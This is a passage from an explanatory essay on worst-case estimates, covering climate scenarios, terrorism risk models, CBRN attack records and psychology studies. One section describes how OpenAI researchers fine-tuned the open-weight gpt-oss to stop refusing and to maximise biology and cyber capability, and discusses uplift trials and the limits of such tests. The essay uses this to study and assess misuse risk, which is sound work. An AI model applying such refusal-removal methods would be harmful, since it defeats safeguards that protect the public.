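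### The 2026 scenarios

In April 2026 the committee that designs the scenarios dropped those with emissions as high as in RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that such emissions "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgement. They also raised the bottom of the range because the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming, at least temporarily.

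The committee asked energy modellers to make the new top scenario, High, "as high as plausible". In High, governments abandon their climate policies and put up trade barriers, and clean technology stops getting cheaper, perhaps because materials run short. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not business as usual. A separate scenario, Medium, continues the policies in place in 2025.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares the new scenarios with the old ones, using one simple climate model for all of them:

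| Scenario | CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming by 2100 (5–95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old top | 126 | 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2°C) |
| High, the new top | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) |

The new top scenario has half the total emissions of the old one, but its warming is only about 30 percent lower. One reason is that the world has already warmed by almost 1.5°C, which lower future emissions cannot undo.

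### Was RCP8.5 ever plausible?

A reader commenting on Schmidt's post quotes Pielke as arguing that RCP8.5 was implausible from the start because it required five times the world's proven coal reserves. The American researcher Jesse Ausubel made the same general complaint about a similar, earlier scenario when he reviewed the IPCC's first report in 1990, and later called that scenario one of "technical regression".

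Chris Smith, who co-wrote the April 2026 paper, disagrees. He told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but has become so because the world slowed the growth of emissions. When the scenario came out, global emissions had risen by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent in a decade, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

The argument from coal reserves is inconclusive, because "reserves" are only the known deposits that companies can profitably extract at current prices with current technology. Much more coal is in the ground, and higher prices or better mining could make some of it worth extracting. Energy modellers had trouble reaching a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre, which is better evidence that RCP8.5 was always unlikely, though it doesn't show that the scenario was impossible.

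Hausfather and colleagues tried to separate real progress from the correction of a misreading. The average published scenario without climate policy leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.8°C in a preliminary version of Medium, so they credit policy and technology with lowering the expected warming by about 0.7°C. RCP8.5 is 1.7°C warmer than Medium, but the remaining 1°C of that gap was never expected warming, because RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome. Crediting climate action with the whole 1.7°C is the same mistake as claiming that the response to Ebola prevented every case in the no-action projection.

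The 0.7°C figure is rough because an average of published scenarios is not a forecast. Many of these scenarios already included some of the fall in clean energy prices, so the real progress may have been larger. But two other organisations made similar estimates before the 2015 Paris Agreement. The International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C of warming, and Climate Action Tracker, which monitors governments' policies, expected 3.6°C but now expects 2.6°C.

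On this evidence, RCP8.5 was a remote possibility in 2011, so critics are right that it was never the expected future. Van Vuuren and colleagues are also right that it has since become less plausible, and the decline has been large.

### Why 4°C is still possible

Ruling out an emissions path doesn't rule out the warming that people associate with it, because warming also depends on how much of the emitted CO₂ stays in the air and how strongly the climate responds.

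The same emissions can lead to very different temperatures, depending on how strongly the climate responds. Scientists measure this response by climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of CO₂ in the air doubles. Hausfather ran each scenario through 841 versions of his climate model, in which the median sensitivity was 3°C and the 5–95 percent range was 2°C to 5.1°C.

Warming can also cause land and oceans to absorb less CO₂, and thawing Arctic soils can release more. In earlier rounds, modellers gave every climate model the same CO₂ concentrations, which left out most of the uncertainty about these feedbacks. When researchers instead gave models RCP8.5's emissions and let them calculate the concentrations, the results for 2100 averaged 44 parts per million higher than in the standard scenario. In the new round, most groups will run their models from emissions.

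In Hausfather's results, the Medium scenario has about a 3 percent chance of reaching 4°C of warming by 2100. The 95th percentile for the High scenario is 4.4°C, so its chance of passing 4°C is more than 5 percent. The ranges for the old and new top scenarios also overlap, because SSP5-8.5 would cause less warming with a weak climate response than High would with a strong one.

Warming continues after 2100 unless emissions fall to about zero. By 2150 the chance of passing 4°C is about 25 percent in the Medium scenario and 60 percent in the High scenario. All these chances assume that the world follows the given scenario. The overall chance of passing 4°C also depends on how likely each scenario is, which the committee declined to estimate.

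### What politicians and activists made of the change

American conservatives had attacked RCP8.5 for years. Project 2025, a set of plans published in 2023 for a second Trump term, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios" on the first day of the term. A White House order of May 2025 noted that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome. Scientists including Hausfather and Peters had indeed given that warning.

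President Trump went much further on 16 May 2026, posting that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (Yandell, 2026) called this misleading and described the change as a regularly scheduled revision. The IPCC doesn't create the scenarios and had made no such admission. A projection of the warming that certain emissions would cause also isn't wrong just because people emit less. After climate talks failed later in the year, Trump said that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell, 2026) found this claim to be false.

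On the other side, the British climate activist Roger Hallam responded to a report that the new worst case was 3.5°C by writing in *Good News* that "our grandchildren will starve to death rather than our children". He was already treating the new top scenario as the expected future. Hallam argues that the climate models are out of date and too mild, but that would be a reason to revise the projections for every scenario, not to expect the highest emissions.

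### Is the new top scenario being misread too?

The detailed emissions data came out on 1 September 2026, and within a week Pielke had tested the High scenario against the historical record. Coal use in High rises to only 1.5 times the 2025 level by 2100, which Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, considers extreme and unlikely but plausible. He objects to the scenario's assumptions about carbon intensity, the carbon released per unit of energy. Carbon intensity has fallen by about 0.4 percent a year since 1900. In High it keeps falling at that rate until 2050 and then levels off, so by 2100 it is 27 percent higher than the long-term trend implies.

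Pielke is right to ask for a justification, since a trend that has lasted more than a century is unlikely to end for no reason. But the committee wanted a scenario at the edge of what is plausible, which has to break with some trends. A 27 percent departure over 75 years is also much smaller than a fivefold increase in coal.

The argument intensified on 22 September, when Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells published an opinion article in the *New York Times*. They wrote that the "high-end warming sometimes described as a 'worst-case scenario'" was still a real possibility. They estimated that warming under today's policies had about a 50% chance of reaching 3°C by 2100 and a 75% chance by 2150.

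Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, called this a Trojan horse for RCP8.5. He pointed out that High's total emissions by 2150 are almost the same as RCP8.5's were by 2100. The committee had energy models only up to 2100. It used simple rules to extend the scenarios further so that scientists could study slow processes such as melting ice sheets, not because it considered those emissions plausible.

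Detlef van Vuuren, who heads the committee, openly acknowledged the resemblance to RCP8.5. He told Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that the new top scenario reaches the old one's emissions outcomes about 50 years later. Hausfather and Wallace-Wells were also right that the climate doesn't stop changing in 2100, an end date that scientists chose for convenience. But Pielke was right that extending a scenario by simple rules is a poor basis for estimating odds, and that the article should not have called the new projections "forecasts".

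Pielke made his own mistake when he wrote that the article gave 3°C a 75 percent likelihood this century. The passage he quoted gives that figure for 2150 and about 50 percent for 2100.

The article's more serious problem is how it treats the Medium scenario. After describing a world 3°C warmer, Hausfather and Wallace-Wells gave odds of reaching it that assume governments keep 2025 policies for the rest of the century and beyond. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that Medium should not be considered "most likely" either. Policies may get stronger or weaker, and Hausfather himself thinks they will probably get stronger. Pielke (2026), in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, selected scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term energy projections, and found a median warming of 2.1°C.

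Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, told Harvey that scientists' reluctance to give probabilities had left scenarios like RCP8.5 "really easily misunderstood". Van Vuuren and colleagues reply that such probabilities depend on judgements that researchers don't widely share. That is a good reason to publish several estimates and explain why they differ. If scientists publish none, readers have to guess, and the history of RCP8.5 suggests that many will guess badly. The review of Britain's response to swine flu similarly recommended publishing forecasts alongside worst cases.

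### The case for studying extremes

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues argued that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes. They called these outcomes "dangerously underexplored" and did not rule out worldwide social collapse or even human extinction, according to Fortune (2022). They wrote that ignoring them would be "naive risk management at best and fatally foolish at worst" (quoted in Inside Climate News, *Scientists Say It's 'Fatally Foolish' To Not Study Catastrophic Climate Outcomes*).

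Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. In their view, climate research already paid too much attention to extremes, because so many studies used scenarios with implausibly high emissions.

Both groups can be right, because a study that uses RCP8.5 is not necessarily a study of catastrophe. A researcher might use the scenario to estimate how much wheat yields would fall, without asking whether food shortages could start a war or bring down a government. The scenarios also leave out such effects. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked energy modellers to assume that climate change does no harm to the economy or society, partly so that researchers who later add the damage don't count it twice. The High scenario therefore combines severe warming with an economy unharmed by it. In reality, severe damage might reduce emissions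 by shrinking the economy, or it might destroy the cooperation countries need to cut emissions.

Researchers can study Kemp's questions without RCP8.5. They can start with the Medium or High scenario, look at the cases in which the climate responds most strongly, and ask how harvests, trade and governments would cope. Those cases also matter for estimates of average harm, because a small chance of extreme warming could dominate the average, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued. Hausfather and colleagues note that the IPCC raised its assessment of the risks at any given temperature in its latest report, so some of the harm that scientists once expected only in a much hotter world could occur at 3°C.

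## Deliberate attacks: the most an attacker could do and what tests and records show

An attacker can wait for bad conditions to coincide, or create them. This weakens the usual reason for discounting a maximal-damage scenario, which is that many unlikely steps would all have to go badly at once. But attackers also make mistakes, and chemical and biological terrorism has so far killed only a tiny fraction of the number of people that theoretical figures suggest it could.

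### Why the probabilities no longer multiply

Suppose a burglar can rob a warehouse only if the guard is away, the alarm is off and the back door is unlocked, and that each of these happens independently on one day in ten. A burglar who turns up on a random day has a one in 1,000 chance of finding all three. A burglar who watches the building every day for three years has about a two in three chance of seeing all three on the same day. A burglar who can lure the guard away and cut the alarm needs only the unlocked door, which happens every ten days on average.

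Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the burglar picks a day at random. Similarly, General Electric's estimate of a one in 400 trillion chance of a failed reactor shutdown would not apply if a saboteur set out to disable the shutdown system.

Analysts of terrorism often estimate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that all three depend on the attacker's decisions. An attacker who waits until success is nearly certain will attack less often than an impatient one, but each attack is more likely to succeed. The analyst therefore can't assign a single probability of success without assuming how long the attacker is willing to wait.

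Attackers can also react to the analysis. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult. The middle one then becomes the most likely. A less knowledgeable attacker might copy the experts' first choice, which would make that attack the most likely even if the experts had ranked the five at random.

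In their main example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared defender. The defender can afford to cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or of both to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these odds, he will choose B, so the defender should prepare for B alone. But he may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work, and fall back on A if it wouldn't. The expected deaths, worked out from Brown and Cox's figures, are:

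| Defence | Attacker knows only the odds | Attacker can find out whether B would work | Attacker can find out about both plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Partial, against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender prepares only for B, the attacker's research on B triples the expected toll. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn should choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here means splitting the budget.

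They also write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since he may give up after discovering that neither would work. This is true of the number of attacks, but expected deaths are never lower in the last column than in the first.

In 2008 a committee of the National Academies found a related fault in the Department of Homeland Security's computer model of bioterrorism. The model treated terrorists' decisions purely as random variables, as if they were natural disasters, and the committee called this "a fundamental problem". It wanted analysts to estimate the probability of each choice from the attackers' goals and the defences they could see. The model also allowed for repeated attacks, but the committee thought the first attack would change all the assumptions behind the estimate for the second. It advised the department not to base decisions on the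 model until it had fixed these and other faults.

### Theoretical tolls and the record

The same committee wrote that a pandemic started by terrorists could cause millions of casualties. But it found that the department's epidemic model needed data that did not exist, so any precise figure would have been doubtful. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained in *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that such assessments had historically focused on worst cases and usually gave little or no thought to actual adversaries.

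Actual adversaries have killed far fewer people. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, counted 565 events involving non-state groups and individuals between 1990 and 2020:

| Type of weapon | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 |
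| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some events appear in more than one row because they involved several types of weapon. The database also includes plots and threats, which lower the average toll per event, and excludes attacks by governments.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came closest to testing what a determined private group could do. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and some estimates put its assets as high as a billion dollars. In March 1995 it carried out a chemical attack on the Tokyo underground that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Jean Pascal Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. An earlier attack, in Matsumoto, had injured about 500. The sect's biological weapons programme failed, although NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it the most extensive of any non-state group.

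Anyone judging the danger by Aum's money, scientists and intentions would have expected a much higher toll. An attacker can make several things go wrong for his victims at once, but only at the steps he understands and controls, and his plan can fail at any of the others.

Many recorded chemical and biological plots never led to an attack, and few harmed large numbers of people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from a database of plots by people who apparently meant to use a weapon. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 led to an attack and 11 killed or injured at least 100 people. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to an attack and none killed or injured that many.

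None in 89 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, by the rule used for reactor-years without an accident. That limit holds only if future plotters resemble past ones. The choice of period also matters. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a medical paper on emergency planning, cites a biological attack in Oregon in 1984 that injured 751 people. That is more than 12 times the number injured in all the biological events that Tin and colleagues counted over the next three decades.

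A deliberate pandemic would also differ from everything in these records because its toll wouldn't depend on how many people the attackers could reach themselves. The records support a low estimate for familiar kinds of attack, but they can't establish an upper limit on the harm an attack could do. They would also become a less reliable guide if a new technology gave plotters the skills they have mostly lacked, which is one reason AI developers test their models for this danger.

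### OpenAI's search for a worst case

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. It loses that control if it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Users can then retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company can't recall the copies they have downloaded.

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which shows little about what a determined person could turn it into. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to find the "ceiling for adversarial misuse" by misusing the model themselves (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

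OpenAI researchers trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They were imitating an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

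On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and no model could complete the hardest exercises without hints. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, but on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training.

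Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available to everyone, without significantly advancing them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Their comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfair to gpt-oss, because they didn't give those models the same malicious training and so probably underestimated the worst they could do.

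### A worst case found by searching is a lower bound

Despite the word "ceiling", this kind of test can't produce an upper bound. Let W be the highest score that any misuser could get out of the model. Testers try some of the possible methods, and F is the best score they find. Since somebody else may find a better method, F can't be higher than W, but it can be lower. A calculated ceiling U, such as the energy released if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, is at least as high as W if its assumptions hold. So

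F ≤ W ≤ U

Suppose T is the highest score that the developer considers safe. If U ≤ T, no misuser can exceed the safe level. If F > T, at least one can, because the testers already have. If F ≤ T, as in OpenAI's case, W may still lie on either side of T, because the testers' failure to exceed T doesn't prove that nobody else could.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they "might undershoot" the maximum. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They looked for signs that they were near the limit. In cybersecurity, none of several other methods raised the score by more than four percentage points, and in biology, taking the most common of many answers didn't help. These results are fair evidence that more effort of the same kind would have gained little, but weaker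 evidence about methods not yet invented, which people can still apply to a model they downloaded in 2025.

Trivial errors in a test can also make a model look safer than it is. *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*, published in November with a new open model, reports that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the marking software counted those answers as missing. The testers noticed the error and corrected for it.

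Tests in which people tamper with a model give a higher, and so more informative, lower bound on its worst-case behaviour than ordinary tests do. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) rightly say that ordinary tests give only a lower bound, but they wrongly say that tampering tests give "tighter upper bounds". The results of tampering tests can serve as a rough upper limit on what misusers with less skill and money than the testers could get the model to do, but only on the assumption that those misusers won't find something the testers missed.

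Some physical worst cases also come from searches. The National Hurricane Center bases its maximal flood maps on simulated storms, and a storm it didn't simulate could in principle exceed them. But forecasters know roughly how fast and how strong hurricanes can be, so they can cover that range fairly evenly, whereas nobody has a comparable account of the ways to retrain a model.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

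An AI model can score highly on a test without being able to help anyone cause casualties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Of these participants, 76 had the internet without AI, and 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

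Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps, but none of the differences in task completion was statistically significant across all participants. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial rules out the strongest claim, that mid-2025 models would make complicated laboratory work easy for most beginners, because 73 of the 77 people who had them failed. The models may still have made a difference, since so few people succeeded that the results are consistent with anything from a three-quarters fall in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they observed,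 they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

An average is also a poor guide to exceptional people, who matter most when a single success could be a catastrophe. If AI enabled just one extra novice in 500 to succeed, a group of 77 would have only about a one in seven chance of including such a person. The participants had just four hours of training in how to use the models, which have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", citing the OpenAI study. But the trial made success easier in one respect, by supplying a working laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

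OpenAI's testers could raise gpt-oss only to about the level of o3 in biology, and o3 was among the models that Hong's participants could use. If o3 and its rivals gave novices a modest benefit at most, gpt-oss probably wouldn't have given them much more. This supports OpenAI's decision as far as beginners in a laboratory are concerned, but it doesn't account for skilled attackers or better ways of retraining the model.

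### Newer tests

AI seems to help novices much more at a computer than at a laboratory bench. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. That study used models of the same generation as Hong's trial, so better models don't explain the difference.

Gupta and colleagues, working with Amazon, ran a much larger test of planning. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only a search engine. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI scored them, but nobody carried any of them out. The model made a material difference only to the radiological plans. After Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer crossed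 the threshold.

The threshold was hard to cross because the improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. With about 45 people in each group, a model could be of some help and still not cross it.

The scores also depended on who gave them. For the biological plans written with AI, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent, while experts in terrorist operations put it at about 20 percent. For the chemical plans, the technical experts put the average chance of carrying out the attack at 11 percent, and gave the same figure for causing at least 100 casualties. This implies that nearly every attack that went ahead would cause at least 100 casualties, but only about 5 percent of the chemical attacks in the historical database did.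 The scenarios in the study involved large crowds, which explains some of the gap. The rest may be because people who judge written plans overlook much of what goes wrong in practice, as it did for Aum.

Developers of open models have come to rely on comparisons with each other's models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report (2026)* argues that releasing its model is unlikely to add to catastrophic risk because the model does no better than similar open ones. Beam's developers compared it with 12 open models and judged its effect on each of the four risks they considered to be "Limited". Both comparisons included gpt-oss, which OpenAI had itself released partly because it was close to its rivals.

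Such a comparison is a reasonable way to check whether one more release makes things worse, but it doesn't limit the total risk. If each new model may be 5 percent more capable than the best one available, the permitted level of capability doubles after 15 releases. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and urged developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

Tse and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages when its risk is tolerable only with safeguards. Their example is GLM-5.3. Its developer first let selected security partners test it, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Giving outsiders more time to search raises the chance that somebody will find a worse case while the developer can still withhold the weights, though it still doesn't produce an upper bound.

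## Experiments on how people read worst cases

In several of the cases above, people mistook an upper bound for a forecast. Psychologists have seldom tested that mistake directly, but they have studied how people read ranges and how much attention they pay to the odds of something frightening. Most participants in these studies were students or people who signed up online.

### Ranges and upper limits

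In *Can > Will* (2013), Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that people asked to complete a statement about what "can" happen tend to choose an extreme value, but people who read such a statement tend to think the stated value is fairly probable. A report that swine flu could kill up to 65,000 people has a similar form. Its writer means that 65,000 is the top of the range, but many readers will think that many deaths are likely.

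Readers can still disagree about how likely a worst case is when they are given both ends of the range. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory found that some people think the values in the middle of a range are the most likely, while others think all the values are equally likely. The first reading was more common among people who were good with numbers and among those who saw a best estimate next to the range.

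Neither reading would have helped with the forecast that variant CJD would kill between 63 and 136,000 people in Britain. The midpoint of that range is about 68,000, but 178 people have died so far. Because the epidemiologists were unsure even of the order of magnitude, the geometric mean is a more sensible midpoint. It is about 2,900, which was still too high but much closer, though few people would think to calculate it.

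The evidence about the label "reasonable worst case" is weaker. Hine's criticism of the phrase in her swine flu review rested on interviews, which can't show how many people misunderstood it or whether another phrase would have worked better. An experiment could test this by giving different groups the same figure under different labels.

### Paying to avoid a shock

Some people know that a worst case is unlikely and still react as if it weren't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when people feel strong emotions, they concentrate on how bad an outcome would be, and its likelihood affects them far less than it should. He didn't claim that they ignore the odds completely.

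Much of the argument rests on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that might give them a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Some read that the chance of a shock was 1 percent, and others that it was 99 percent. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report median answers of $7 and $10. The second group faced a risk 99 times greater but would pay only 1.43 times as much to avoid it.

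If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so the roughly $7 people offered was about 70 times too much. Other participants considered a possible $20 penalty instead of a shock. They would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance of the penalty as to avoid a 1 percent chance. That is still well short of the 99-fold difference in probability, but much closer to it than the offers for the shock.

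Each person saw only one probability, so nobody could compare 1 percent with 99 percent. The experiment therefore shows that people don't scale their reaction to a single stated probability, but they might do better if they saw two. The shocks were also imaginary, and someone who has no idea what a shock is worth may just name a small sum.

The same article reported a companion study in which 40 participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss. When the chance of getting the prize was only 1 percent, 70 percent did, which suggested that a low probability reduces the appeal of an emotional prize less than that of money. An international team repeated this study with 7,218 people. In their sample, 51 percent chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a slight difference in the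 opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists this as a failed replication and includes no attempt to repeat the shock study.

In a related experiment with real shocks at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, 37 people made 60 choices between a stronger but less likely shock and a weaker but more likely one. They gave too much weight to low probabilities, but only about as much as people in other experiments who considered losing money. The typical participant treated a one in six chance, or 17 percent, as if it were about 23 percent. If the same curve holds for rarer events, a 99 percent chance would count for about 23 times as much as a 1 percent chance, which is close to the ratio for the $20 penalty and far above the 1.43 for the imagined shock. But the researchers used no probability below one in six, so they didn't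 test how people react to rare dangers.

### Side effects and arsenic

Better evidence for probability neglect comes from choices between medicines. In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) asked 82 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as fever or memory loss. Each student then chose between pairs of medicines, for example one with a 15 percent chance of fever and one with a 10 percent chance of diarrhoea. Each also chose between pairs of gambles in which the sums they had named replaced the side effects.

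Students' choices in the two tasks matched only 55 percent of the time, barely more than chance, though they would have matched throughout if students had treated the tasks alike. In the money task, most students' choices fitted a model that accounts for probability. In the medicine task, many more students followed the minimax rule, choosing the option with the milder worst outcome, however likely that outcome was. In an earlier, similar experiment, 76 percent of participants appeared to use the minimax rule for medicines, while 73 percent used expected values for money.

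Emotion may not be the whole explanation. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, suggested that people find it easy to combine a probability with a sum of money but hard to combine it with something that isn't a number. Suter and her colleagues tested this by showing half of the students their own price next to each side effect, but it made no difference. However, the students rated the side effects as only slightly more upsetting than losing the equivalent money, 6.3 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale, so a small difference in feeling would have to explain a large difference in behaviour. The researchers had also designed nearly all the pairs so that the minimax rule and the probability-based model would usually disagree. The two may often agree in everyday choices.

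Sunstein tried to vary the emotion while keeping the danger the same. He and Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Half of the students also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful", which adds little to what most people already believe about cancer. The table gives the mean answers, with medians in brackets:

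| Cancer risk | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

A tenfold increase in the risk raised the mean about fourfold when the description was plain, but by less than a fifth when it was vivid. With the vivid description, the median was higher for the smaller risk. An earlier version of the experiment at the University of Chicago gave similar results.

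The groups were very small. Only 19 and 15 students considered the smaller risk at Harvard, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser cautioned that the Chicago sample was too small for firm conclusions. The answer sheet may also have hidden some sensitivity to probability, because students had to tick $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more. Someone who would pay $100 to remove the larger risk should pay $10 to remove the smaller one, but the sheet had no option between $0 and $25.

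Sunstein and Zeckhauser also cite a 1998 study by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People responded to a large difference in probability when the source was radon, but not when it was nuclear waste. They also felt more threatened by the nuclear waste when the risks were identical. Sandman and his colleagues attributed this to outrage that somebody else creates the risk from nuclear waste. If they are right, probability neglect doesn't require a catastrophe, and readers may respond differently to the same worst case depending on who is to blame for it.

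### Detailed scenarios

Most people learn about a worst case through a detailed story, and each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. For example, a flood caused by an earthquake can't be more likely than a flood from any cause, because the second category includes the first.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman split 245 students in Canada into two groups. One group estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2 percent for any such flood and 3.1 percent for one caused by the earthquake. The earthquake made the flood more believable by giving it a cause.

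In a 1993 study that Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, even though the second policy also covers terrorism.

The two groups' flood estimates can't both be right, but the study doesn't show which is wrong. The longer description may have led people to exaggerate the danger, or it may have reminded them of a real danger that the other group had overlooked. A detailed scenario can therefore improve a reader's judgement if it reveals an overlooked way for a disaster to happen, but it misleads when the reader treats the added steps as evidence for the conclusion.

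Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, people imagined a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict more wins. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll explained this by availability, the tendency to judge an event likely if it comes to mind easily.

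This can also make it hard to reassure people. A 1994 study by Alhakami and Slovic, again described by Sunstein and Zeckhauser, found that discussing an unlikely danger made people more worried about it, even when the discussion was mostly trustworthy assurances that the risk was tiny. An official who explains at length why a worst case won't happen may make listeners picture it more clearly.

### How the question affects the answer

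The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risks mentioned earlier. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median estimate was 5 percent.

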